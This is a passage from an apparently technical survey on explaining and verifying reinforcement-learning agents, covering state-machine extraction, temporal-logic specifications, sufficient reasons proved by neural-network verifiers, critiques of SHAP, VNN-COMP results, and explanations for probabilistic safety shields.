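2. Train two small networks, one for each kind of record, to compress it into a code whose entries can only be −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the original from the code.
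3. Insert these networks into the agent, so that its memory and observations pass through the codes. If its actions change, train it further to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Run the altered agent, treat each distinct code as a memory state or an observation, and write down the transitions that occur.
5. Merge states and observations that are equivalent, to obtain the smallest machine with the same behavior.

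They first tried the method on artificial tasks for which they knew the correct machine, which is a much stronger test than asking whether a description looks reasonable. On one family of tasks, some of which required memory, it recovered the exact minimal machine in 11 of 12 runs.

Koul and colleagues obtained a state machine with 3 states and 10 observations from an agent with a perfect score of 21 in Atari Pong, and the machine also scored 21. Each observation led to the same next state whatever the current state, so the machine needed no memory. The machine for Bowling had only one observation, so it went through a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen. The researchers note that this isn't obvious from watching the agent play.

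The match was worse in two other games. In Breakout, the original network scored 773 and the altered ones scored between 377 and 423. After clearing the first wall of bricks, a player has to press a button to continue, and the altered agent didn't press it. This moment is rare, so the codes had reconstructed it badly. A state machine extracted from the altered agent would misrepresent what the original does there.

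### One Pong player, two descriptions

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging states can also hide how a machine works, because the merged states often combined scenes that a person would see as unrelated. The team therefore kept the large machines and simplified only the drawings, for instance by replacing a long chain of states with a single arrow. The states still shown were mainly decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

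One of their Pong machines had 383 states, none of them decision points. Its minimal version had 3 states, all of them decision points. Both scored 21. The large machine appears to play a memorized sequence without using the screen, while the small one appears to react to the screen at every step. Both descriptions can fit the same agent because the game was deterministic. The large machine had 369 observations for its 383 states, so almost every observation occurred at only one point in the sequence, and the agent could have used either its memory or the screen to choose its actions.

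Another Pong machine had a single decision point after simplification, which it reached once in every round. The ball's starting position differed slightly between odd and even rounds, and the machine used a different sequence of moves for each. An attention map for this decision highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which made the decision look tactical. Danesh and colleagues removed all but one of the branches, and the score remained 21. They could do the same in all seven Atari games they studied, and the resulting agents played just as well without using the screen.

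The original Pong agent used the ball's position in this decision, but it didn't need to. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes to a shop by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The temperature is the true reason for the driver's choice, but knowing it doesn't help anyone understand how to reach the shop.

These results depend on games that run the same way every time. On cart-pole with random starting positions, the pruned machine had two decision points, and its choices depended mainly on the pole's velocity and angle, as one would expect. In a spacecraft-landing task, the two machines still had 184 and 230 decision points, too many to explain briefly. In Atari games with added randomness, different runs had few states in common, and the method often failed to produce a machine that the researchers could easily analyze.

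### Inferring an objective as a formula

Rules and state machines describe how an agent chooses its next action, while a formula in temporal logic can describe what its runs achieve over time, such as "eventually reach the destination, and never collide". Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, infer such formulas from recorded behavior in Markov decision processes. The usual alternative is to infer a reward function, which they consider hard to explain and unable to represent complex goals over time. They look for formulas that are simple and explain the behavior well. Both criteria are needed because a formula that listed the recorded runs would fit perfectly, and one that was true of every possible run would be very short, but neither would identify a goal.

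*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) presents a method that searches for a formula separating desirable from undesirable policies, using a model checker to guide the search. The formula might be "reach the goal with probability at least 0.9", if the good policies satisfy it and the bad ones don't. It shows how the policies differ, which can be more useful than a long list of properties they share.

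A formula can hold in every run without being something the agent pursues. For example, "whenever a pedestrian steps onto the road, the vehicle eventually stops" is true of any drive without pedestrians. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, studies this problem for formulas that people give to agents as specifications, but it affects inferred formulas as well. In one example, an agent crosses a frozen lake under the specification

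F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset),

where F means "eventually", G means "always" and → means "implies". The agent must reach the goal, avoid the holes, and visit a square marked "reset" at some point after any visit to a square marked "act". Two paths satisfy this in eight moves. One visits "act" and later "reset", while the other never visits "act".

To determine whether the reset requirement mattered on a path, Bacchiani treats "reset" as impossible, which turns the last clause into "never visit act". The second path still satisfies the formula, so the requirement didn't matter there. The first path fails, so it depended on the reset. The vacuity score is the share of successful runs in which the requirement didn't matter. If an agent takes the second path in 9 of 10 successful runs, its score is 0.9. The same calculation can also find the lowest score that any sufficiently successful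 policy could have, which shows whether a high score is due to the environment or to the agent's learning. Here the first path is available, so the environment doesn't force a high score.

A low score shows that the requirement affected whether the runs satisfied the formula, but not that it influenced what the agent learned. Bacchiani proves that weakening the requirement, retraining the agent and comparing the two policies can be an invalid test of that influence, because the same policy may be optimal under both versions of the formula. Any difference between the two policies may then come only from how the learning algorithm happened to choose among equally good ones.

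## Proving which inputs force a neural network's actions

Rules inferred from recordings can fit everything an agent did and still fail in a state that nobody recorded. If the agent is a neural network, a verifier (a solver specialized in neural networks) can prove claims such as "while the traffic light is red, this agent brakes, whatever its other inputs are." The verifier works with the network's own weights, so its proofs apply to the agent itself and need no surrogate.

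### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Suppose the vehicle has three features, each either 0 or 1. Feature a is 1 if the traffic light is red, b is 1 if the brake lights in front are on, and c is 1 if the gap to the car in front is shrinking. The network brakes when

2a + b + c ≥ 2.

The state is now (1,1,1), so the vehicle brakes. The red light forces braking by itself, since 2a is already 2. Together, the brake lights and the shrinking gap also force it, because they add up to 2 even if the light is green. The brake lights alone don't, because the sum could then be as low as 1.

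A sufficient reason is a set of features which, held at their present values, forces the decision whatever the other features are. The research literature calls it an abductive explanation. Let v be the present state and N(x) the action the network chooses in state x. A set of features E is a sufficient reason if

for every state x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E) ⇒ N(x) = N(v).

The set of all features always meets this condition but explains nothing, so researchers look for smaller sets. A sufficient reason E is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. Formally, for each feature j in E, some state y agrees with v on the rest of E but has N(y) ≠ N(v). A sufficient reason is minimum if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. In the example, {a} and {b, c} are both minimal, but only {a} is minimum.

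A contrastive explanation is a set of features C whose change could alter the decision:

there is a state x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside C, and N(x) ≠ N(v).

Changing only the traffic light leaves a sum of 2, so the vehicle still brakes. If the brake lights also go off, the sum is 1 and the vehicle doesn't brake. The minimal contrastive sets are {a, b} and {a, c}. This means the vehicle would not have braked if the light had been green and either the brake lights had been off or the gap had been steady.

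Each of these two families determines the other. A hitting set for a family of sets contains at least one member of every set in it. The minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and the same relation holds in reverse. For example, if the contrastive sets are {a, b} and {a, c}, the minimal sufficient reasons are {a} and {b, c}, whose minimal hitting sets are {a, b} and {a, c}. A sufficient reason must hit every contrastive set because otherwise all the features in some contrastive set would be free to change, and the decision could change with them.

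This duality explains the earlier case of a vehicle whose radar and camera both report an obstacle. Each sensor alone is a sufficient reason for braking, but the only minimal contrastive set contains both. "Because of the radar" is therefore correct as a sufficient reason, but it doesn't imply that the vehicle would have kept its speed without the radar.

Both kinds of explanation depend on which states count as possible, so they can change even when the network stays the same. Suppose that in real traffic the brake lights in front are on exactly when the gap is shrinking, so b and c are always equal. Holding either one at 1 then also holds the other at 1, so {b} and {c} each become a sufficient reason. The only possible state in which the network doesn't brake is now (0,0,0), so the only minimal contrastive set is {a, b, c}.

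### Finding a reason one feature at a time

To test whether a set of features E is sufficient, a verifier searches for an input that keeps the features in E at their present values but leads to a different action. If the result is "unsatisfiable", no such input exists and E forces the action. If the result is "satisfiable", the verifier returns such an input, and the features outside E form a contrastive set.

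A greedy algorithm uses these queries to find a minimal reason. It starts by holding every feature at its present value, then tries to release them one at a time. If the action can't change, the feature stays free. If it can, the algorithm holds that feature for good. In the example, with the features in the order a, b, c, it works like this:

| Feature to release | Features still held | Can the vehicle fail to brake? | Outcome |
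|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | No, the sum is at least 2 | Release a |
| b | c | Yes, in state (0,0,1) | Hold b |
| c | b | Yes, in state (0,1,0) | Hold c |

The result is {b, c}. If the algorithm tested the features in the order c, b, a, it would release c and b and return {a}. It needs only one query per feature, because a feature it had to hold can't become unnecessary once fewer of the others are held. But the order determines which minimal reason it finds, and that reason may not be a minimum one. Finding a minimum reason can take exponentially many queries.

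Each query can also be hard to answer. Many networks consist of neurons that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron therefore has two cases, and once a verifier chooses a case for every neuron, the network becomes a linear formula. But 16 neurons have 65,536 combinations of cases, and 64 neurons have about 18 quintillion. Modern verifiers avoid checking most of these by calculating bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds rule out a different action, the query is settled. If not, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates tighter bounds for each. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

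### Reasons for a whole sequence of actions

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, extended sufficient reasons from single decisions to sequences. They explain a run of k steps with a list of sets E₁, …, Eₖ, one for each step. Let s₁, …, sₖ be the recorded states, and let T(x, y) mean that the network's action in state x can lead to state y. The list is a sufficient reason if, for all states x₁, …, xₖ,

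T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (each xᵢ agrees with sᵢ on Eᵢ) ⇒ N(xᵢ) = N(sᵢ) at every step.

Explaining each step separately can give reasons that are longer than necessary. Suppose the vehicle brakes at two steps in a row, in state (1,1,1) both times, and the traffic light can't change in the fraction of a second between them. The smallest reason for each step is {a}, so the combined list is ({a}, {a}). But if the light is red at step 1, it is also red at step 2, so ({a}, ∅) forces both actions with half as many inputs.

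Bassan and colleagues compared four methods:

1. The one-shot method joins k copies of the network into one large network, adds the environment's rules as constraints, and explains the result as a single decision. Each query covers all k copies, so it can become extremely slow.
2. The independent method explains each step separately and combines the reasons. The result does force the actions but may contain unnecessary features.
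3. The incremental method starts by holding every feature at every step. It removes features from step 1 first, then from step 2, and so on. While it works on a step, all later states are completely fixed, so their actions can't change and each query needs only one copy of the network. To find a minimum reason, it has to try every possible reason at each step.
4. The reverse method looks for contrastive sets at each step and works backwards to find out whether the change could really have happened. It then calculates a minimum hitting set of everything it has found, which is a minimum reason by the duality.

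The method checks backward because earlier states can prevent a change. At step 2, the set {a, b} is contrastive on its own, since the vehicle wouldn't brake with a green light and no brake lights in front. But the light can be green at step 2 only if it was already green at step 1, so the contrastive set for the whole run is ({a}, {a, b}). If no earlier states could have led to the changed state, the method discards the set as spurious.

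### Results in a grid world and on a robot

Bassan and colleagues tried the methods on two navigation tasks. In GridWorld, an agent moves towards a target on a 10 by 10 grid. Its eight features are its own coordinates, the target's coordinates and four obstacle sensor readings. The TurtleBot robot's nine features are seven laser distance readings and the distance and angle to its target. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 8 neurons for GridWorld and two layers of 32 for TurtleBot.

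They recorded 100 runs of each task, with 6 to 14 steps in GridWorld and 6 to 8 in TurtleBot. They also explained the first step of each run, the first two steps, and so on, which gave 931 cases for GridWorld and 647 for TurtleBot. The time limit was three hours per step. The table shows the results of the search for minimum reasons. Times and sizes are averages over the cases each method solved.

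| Method | GridWorld: solved | Time | Features | TurtleBot: solved | Time | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 29.8% | 405 s | 14 | 27.1% | 2,228 s | 6 |
| Independent | 98.3% | 4 s | 35 | 100% | 77 s | 17 |
| Incremental | 17.9% | 1,396 s | 7 | 28.8% | 637 s | 6 |
| Reverse | 99.7% | 39 s | 7 | 96.8% | 267 s | 5 |

The reverse method found the shortest reasons. The independent method was faster, but its reasons were five times as long in GridWorld and more than three times as long for TurtleBot. TurtleBot's reasons were longer because explaining each step separately repeats the same information. When the robot turns by 30 degrees, six of its seven laser readings move to the neighboring sensor, so the readings at one step largely determine those at the next.

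In the GridWorld results, the one-shot method returned reasons with up to 32 features, while the reverse method solved all but about three of the 931 cases and never returned a reason with more than 16. This is odd because both methods should return a reason of the smallest possible size, so the sizes should match whenever both succeed.

When any minimal reason was acceptable, the incremental method took about 1 second in GridWorld, compared with 304 seconds for the one-shot method. For TurtleBot, it took 764 seconds, compared with 1,084.

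In one GridWorld run of eight steps, five of the 64 inputs were enough to force the entire path. They were four of the location readings at the first step and one obstacle sensor reading at the sixth. The proof shows that, with these five fixed, the agent would have taken the same path for any values of the other 59 inputs that the rules allow.

### Importance scores and what they leave out

Most people who want to know which features mattered use a faster tool that scores each feature's importance. Two popular ones are LIME and SHAP, neither of which proves anything about the network. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behavior near one state, and SHAP estimates a quantity from game theory called the Shapley value.

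Bassan and colleagues had LIME and SHAP each choose as many features as the reverse method's reason contained, then checked whether those features forced the actions. For single steps in GridWorld, LIME's features forced the action in 15% of cases and SHAP's in 2%. For single steps in TurtleBot, the figures were 20% and 23%. With two or more steps, neither tool exceeded 2.1% on either task.

This test is demanding because the tools must find a sufficient set of the smallest possible size, and a single wrong feature counts as failure. They also weren't designed to find such sets. It would be useful to know how many of their top-ranked features must be held fixed before the action is certain. Still, the result is a good reason not to read a list of high-scoring inputs as the ones that made the agent act.

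Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and colleagues make a broader objection, which applies even if a tool calculates Shapley values perfectly. A hypothetical vehicle decides how hard to brake based on two features, the traffic light and the road. If the light is red, it always brakes with force 1. If the light is green, it brakes with force 4 for an obstacle and force 0 on a clear road. When the light is red and the road is clear, the force is 1, and the red light is the only minimal sufficient reason for it.

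Suppose all four states are equally likely, so the average force is (1 + 1 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 1.5. The Shapley calculation reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected force:

- If the light comes first, learning that it is red lowers the expected force from 1.5 to 1, a change of −0.5. The clear road then changes nothing.
- If the road comes first, learning that it is clear lowers the expected force from 1.5 to 0.5, a change of −1. The red light then raises it to 1, a change of +0.5.

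The Shapley value, the average over both orders, is (−0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0 for the light and (0 − 1) / 2 = −0.5 for the road. The light forces the decision but scores zero, while the road, which makes no difference when the light is red, gets the only nonzero score.

The critics call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can score higher than relevant ones for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives a case in which an irrelevant feature has the highest score. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that SHAP's results almost never matched the exact Shapley values on models simple enough for the exact values to be calculated. *Explainability is NOT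 a Game* (2023) suggests that the scores mislead partly because the calculation includes sets of features that it should exclude.

One answer to this objection is that Shapley values measure something different, namely how much a feature moves the output away from its average, and a clear road does lower the average braking force. A feature that is irrelevant in the critics' sense in one state may also matter a great deal in others. If a feature doesn't affect the output in any state, the version of SHAP that varies features independently gives it a score of zero, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes. The version that follows the correlations in the data guarantees this only if the features are independent, so it could give a nonzero score to a feature that the network ignores, much as a surrogate can.

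Other researchers have tried to repair the scores. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests that a wider family of measures derived from the Shapley value could avoid its theoretical drawbacks. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists several proposed alternatives, including power indices, which measure a voter's influence on the outcome of a vote. For the artificial vehicle, the features could be treated as voters, with a set of features winning if it forces the decision. The red light wins alone and the road never helps, so the light would receive all the credit.

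The critics have become more favorable to Shapley values. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue that researchers can keep Shapley values if they change the definition of SHAP scores, and they propose a new definition. But in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still describe the use of Shapley values in explanations as a prime example of a provable lack of rigor. Their criticism is convincing for anyone who wants to know what forced a particular action, but weaker for someone who only wants a rough idea of which features a model generally responds to.

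### The nearest state with a different action

In small games with discrete states, *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds exact answers without a verifier by searching the states directly and querying the agent's action in each one. This works for any deterministic policy and requires no access to the network's weights.

A person describes the state as a list of factors. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical factors, such as coordinates, plus 1 for every other factor that differs. The search starts from the present state and examines its neighbors, which are one unit away, then their neighbors. It continues only through states with the same action. The same-action states it reaches make up the robustness region. The closest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals, which show the smallest changes that would alter the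 decision. The search always finds them because every state closer than the nearest counterfactual has the original action.

In the example with three features, the nearest states without braking are (0,0,1) and (0,1,0), each two changes away. They correspond to the contrastive sets {a, b} and {a, c}. The robustness region contains all five states in which the vehicle brakes.

Elashkin and Grumberg applied this to a game in which a taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. In a state where the taxi was at the passenger's location, an untrained agent drove north into a wall. Its robustness region consisted of nine apparently unrelated states. The fully trained agent picked up the passenger, and its region consisted of three states that differed only in the destination. If the taxi or the passenger was somewhere else, the agent drove on. This is the right behavior, because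 a pickup requires the taxi and the passenger to be in the same place, whatever the destination.

Training had the opposite effect in a state where the taxi still had to drive to the passenger. A half-trained agent drove the wrong way, and any small change altered its action, so its region contained one state. The fully trained agent correctly drove south, and its region contained 125 states.

In another game, an agent moved through an empty room towards a goal. In one state it moved forward, but the region for that decision had only two states. Elashkin and Grumberg interpret this as a fragile decision and a lack of confidence. However, the region for the correct pickup had only three states, so a small region can indicate either precision or fragility. A person has to check which changes alter the action and judge whether they should.

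The exact search is slow when the region is large. Elashkin and Grumberg also offer a version that stops once it finds the nearest counterfactuals. This version still shows what would have changed the decision, but it may not show the full region.

### Many valid reasons and impossible states

A proof that a reason is sufficient does not show that it is the only one. If a vehicle brakes when at least five of its ten warning sensors are on, and all ten are on, then any five form a minimal sufficient reason for braking. There are 252 such reasons, all the same size, so reporting just one is accurate but rather arbitrary.

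This also lets developers mislead people with proven reasons. The greedy algorithm tries to release features in a chosen order, so a developer who wants to leave out a feature can put it first. With the order a, b, c, the explanation for the braking included the brake lights and the gap but not the red light. A lender could hide the use of race in the same way if other features were enough to force the decision. An auditor can guard against this by asking for the contrastive sets as well. By the duality, a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set. The red light is in both contrastive sets here, so the auditor would probably notice it.

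Another problem is that the standard definition covers every combination of feature values, including those that can't occur. A feature may appear in a reason only because it rules out an impossible case, such as a car ahead that is braking hard while the gap grows. Bassan and colleagues' method uses rules about transitions to exclude some impossible sequences. Elashkin and Grumberg, by contrast, deliberately include unreachable states in STACHE to examine how the agent would behave in hypothetical situations.

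Excluding impossible states gives shorter reasons, but these reasons depend on the environment model being right. The reason {b} was sufficient only because the gap was always shrinking when the brake lights were on. If the car in front has a faulty switch that leaves its brake lights on, the state (0,1,0) can occur, and in that state the vehicle doesn't brake. The longer reason {b, c} would still be correct.

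Sufficient reasons also don't reveal how the network works inside. The condition 2a + b + c ≥ 2 is equivalent to "a, or both b and c." One network might add up weighted inputs while another checks these two cases separately, yet both would have the same reasons in every state. Reasons that are faithful to the network's behavior are enough for many purposes, but an engineer who wants to repair the network may need to know more. Bassan and colleagues suggest extending their approach to the neurons in the hidden layers.

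### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition, VNN-COMP. In each task, the verifier has a limited time to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 25 sets of tasks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

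The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, which uses graphics processors to calculate bounds and splits a task when the bounds are too loose. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 3,108.

The networks varied greatly in size and difficulty:

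| Set of tasks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions |
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Certifies the safety of a controller |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Classifies images with a small transformer |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | Classifies images |

Verification is therefore feasible for agents with a few meaningful inputs. ACAS Xu is the closest to the examples here, since its networks use five input features to choose among five actions. When researchers first verified its properties, some checks took days or did not finish. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each property.

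Verifiers that can handle large image networks may still be far from explaining those networks' decisions. For ViT, the verifier only has to show that the answer stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. A query for a sufficient reason lets the free features take any value, which is usually much harder to verify. Finding a reason also takes many queries, because the greedy algorithm makes one query per input. VGGNet16 has 150,528 inputs, and the competition allowed an average of 20 minutes per task. At that rate, the algorithm would need almost six years to find one minimal reason.

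Even small transformers are still hard to verify. The two in the ViT set had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. Language models have billions of parameters. One set of tasks, safeNLP, concerns text. In these tasks, a language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a small network classifies them. The verifier checks only the small network, so the proof doesn't cover the language model.

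Some questions about ordinary image classifiers are also still hard to answer. While preparing a set of tasks for 2026, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six networks trained to resist small changes. It failed to answer 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each. For one network, it failed on over 14% of the questions.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for a new tool called Agate. Agate's developer blames a late bug for part of its poor performance. The true counts may be higher, because the organizers often don't know the right answer in advance, and a false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also reason about exact numbers, while a running network rounds its calculations, and this rounding can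 change the answer in borderline cases.

A tool could reduce the need for trust by producing a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition. The 2026 edition also introduced a new format in which a property can refer to several uses of the same network, as questions about a sequence of an agent's actions do.

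## Explaining why a safety shield forbids an action

Proving what a large neural network will do is often too slow, but developers can restrict its actions without analyzing it. A shield blocks an agent's actions when their risk is too high. Developers compute it from an environment model and a specification, so the network that chooses among the remaining actions can be of any size. The shield is usually a table that lists the allowed actions for every state. A table with 200,000 entries doesn't show why an action is forbidden, so it needs an explanation almost as much as the network does.

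### Computing the risk of an action

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues developed shields for environments that involve chance. Earlier shields ruled out safety violations completely, which may be impossible if, for example, brakes can fail. Theirs allow a small probability of violation.

The calculation needs a specification, such as "no collision", and a horizon h, which is the number of steps to look ahead. Let risk(s, h) be the lowest probability of a violation within h steps that any policy can achieve from state s. Let risk(s, a, h) be the lowest probability that is still achievable after the agent takes action a. If P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, then

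risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1),

where the sum covers all next states s′. The risk of the state itself, risk(s, h), is the smallest of these values over all actions. A state that already violates the specification has risk 1, and any other state has risk 0 when no steps remain. A model checker starts from these values and works up to h one step at a time.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the horizon is two steps. After its next action, the vehicle will have either a wide or a narrow gap to the object ahead. If the gap is narrow, braking fails to prevent a collision with probability 0.6 and every other action is certain to cause one, so the state's risk is 0.6. If the gap is wide, the best action leaves a risk of 0.02. Braking now always leads to the wide gap, so its risk is 0.02. Keeping the speed leads to either gap with equal chance, so its risk is

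0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.31.

The shield therefore allows the vehicle to brake but not to keep its speed. The figure of 0.31 assumes that the vehicle takes the safest action at every later step, so it is the best any agent could achieve.

Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold instead of a fixed one. They choose a number δ between 0 and 1 and block an action if δ times its risk is greater than the lowest risk of any action in that state. With δ = 0.5, the shield still blocks keeping the speed, because 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.155 is more than 0.02. In an emergency where the two actions have risks of 0.5 and 0.6, it allows both, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 is less than 0.5. A fixed threshold of 0.1 would allow neither, so it needs an extra rule for such states.

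The model can be much smaller than the full environment because it only has to include what matters for safety. For example, a taxi's risk of collision doesn't depend on which of 40 passengers are still waiting. Leaving this out makes the model about a trillion times smaller, since 40 yes-or-no facts have 2⁴⁰ combinations. In experiments with Pac-Man and warehouse robots, Jansen and colleagues built models at least ten billion times smaller than the full ones.

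### Three trees for one blocked action

In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues add explanations to this kind of shield, with a fixed threshold. They first sort all states into four categories:

| Category | Risk | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No action exceeds the threshold | Every action |
| Critical | Some actions exceed it, others don't | Only the actions within the threshold |
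| Dangerous | Every action exceeds it, but no violation has happened yet | Only the action with the lowest risk |
| Unsafe | The violation has already happened | Nothing |

The vehicle in the calculation above is in a critical state, because braking is within the threshold and keeping the speed isn't.

Rieder and colleagues illustrate their explanations with a vehicle at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. The shield forbids the vehicle from keeping its speed. To explain why to a human operator, the method produces up to three trees, each more detailed than the one before.

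The explanation begins with a decision tree for the state's category. The method computes this tree in advance for all states. In this example, its tests show that the state is critical because the obstacle is 4 metres away, which is between 3 and 10 metres.

The operator can then ask for a second decision tree, which covers only the states that reach the same leaf of the category tree. Its leaves list the allowed actions. Here only braking is allowed, because the distance is less than 5 metres. The operator can also see from the tree why keeping the speed is not allowed, since it would be if the distance were greater than 5 metres.

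If the operator still wants to know why keeping the speed is unsafe, the method builds an execution tree, which shows possible futures instead of tests. In this example, keeping the speed takes the vehicle to position 5, only 2 metres from the obstacle. From there it collides within two steps even if it brakes.

When the outcome depends on chance, the execution tree must include enough possible futures to justify blocking the action. The method assumes that the agent takes the forbidden action now and the safest available action in every other state. It then collects the most probable runs that end in a violation until their total probability exceeds the threshold. In the earlier calculation, the run "keep the speed, reach the narrow gap, fail to brake in time" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This exceeds the threshold of 0.1, so the tree can leave out the run through the wide gap,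 which would add only 0.01. The tree's total is therefore enough to show that the action is too risky, but it is lower than the full risk.

The total can also be too high. If a run returns to the state in question, the method has the agent take the forbidden action again, whereas the risk calculation assumes that the agent takes only the safest actions after the first time. On a slippery surface, for example, an agent could slide back and repeat the mistake. The shield's verdict is still correct because the model checker computes it separately, but some of the runs may show an agent acting less safely than the risk calculation assumes.

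### How small the trees are

Rieder and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In Frozen Lake, the agent may accept a risk of falling into a hole of up to 0.075. In a highway simulation, a car has to keep a safe distance from other vehicles. In TaxiNet, an aircraft has to stay close to the centerline while taxiing. The last two tasks have a risk threshold of 0, so the shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation in the model. The table shows the size of the shield's lookup table and the number of nodes in each kind of tree.

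| Task | Lookup table | One tree for the whole shield | Category tree | Action tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| TaxiNet, two versions | 1,105 and 1,107 | 39 and 37 | 21 and 33 | 6 and 5 |

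The paper reports trees several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield, which holds for the largest highway task, where the category tree is about 4,000 times smaller than the table. But this comparison favors the tree, because a category tree doesn't list the allowed actions. The single tree for the whole shield does list them, and it is about 400 times smaller than the table on the same task and about 30 times smaller on TaxiNet. Splitting the single tree into smaller ones helps most when it is large. On the largest task, a reader who needs one category tree and one action tree looks at about 100 nodes instead of 555. On the smallest, the single tree has only 7 nodes, and splitting it gains nothing. Even when the average tree is small, an individual tree can be large. With two lanes and variable speed, one action tree has 81 nodes while the others are small.

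Small trees depend on good features. In Frozen Lake, the researchers supplied the distance to the nearest hole in each direction, because the agent's coordinates alone would describe the danger badly. Even with these features, the trees were larger when holes covered 20% of the grid instead of 4%, because nearby holes interact. In the largest highway task, much of the category tree deals with special cases, such as moving to the right lane and braking just in time. Rieder and colleagues note that a feature for these cases would shrink the tree drastically, but designing it would take detailed knowledge of the task.

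On a laptop, computing the shield took between 0.1 and 50 seconds, and learning a tree usually took one to four seconds, with a maximum of 17.4. This is easily fast enough for an investigator, but too slow to warn a passenger before the car brakes.

### What the trees explain

The category tree matches the shield's categories on every state in the model, which is a much stronger guarantee than a fidelity score. A computer can check whether an action tree meets the same standard by comparing the tree's answer with the table for each of the finitely many states. An exact tree could replace the part of the table it describes, so its explanation is faithful to the shield.

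The shield blocks an action because the risk exceeds the threshold. The two decision trees describe the states in which it does so. "Because the distance is less than 5 metres" correctly summarises those states but doesn't mention collisions. The execution tree shows how the distance is connected to the risk of a collision.

None of the trees explains the agent's own preferences. The shield fully explains why the vehicle brakes when braking is the only action allowed, but when the road is clear and the shield allows every action, the reasons for braking are hidden in the network. The trees therefore explain more of an agent's behavior in dangerous surroundings than in ordinary ones. If the agent's policy were itself a decision tree, like the Pong player's, its actions would have readable reasons in both.

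Even when the shield allows only one action, the network might have chosen it anyway. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind of shield that lets the agent propose an action first and replaces it if necessary. With such a shield, a log of the proposed actions can show what caused the agent to brake. The shield caused it if the agent had proposed keeping its speed, but if the agent had already proposed braking, the cause was the network's own computation.

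A shield can also influence an agent's preferences during training. Rieder and colleagues found that, in Frozen Lake, agents trained with the shield learned to reach the goal, while those trained without it stayed near the start because they couldn't explore the area around the holes without falling in.

Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes in a tree. They haven't yet tested whether people understand the trees, and they list a user study as future work.

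### Small risks that add up

A threshold of 0.2 on each action doesn't keep the total probability of a violation below 0.2, even if the environment model is perfect. Heck and colleagues show this with a small model that translates easily to the vehicle. Suppose it has two chances to overtake, one after the other, each with a 0.1 probability of a collision. After that it has to cross a junction where a collision also has probability 0.1. The shield computes the risk of overtaking the first time on the assumption that the vehicle won't overtake again, so the risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the shield allows it. If the vehicle survives, the same calculation gives 0.19 for the second chance, and the shield allows that too. But a vehicle that overtakes both times has a total risk of

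0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271.

The shield uses only the present state, so it doesn't account for past risk. This isn't a problem when the threshold is 0, as in the highway and TaxiNet results, because no allowed action adds risk.

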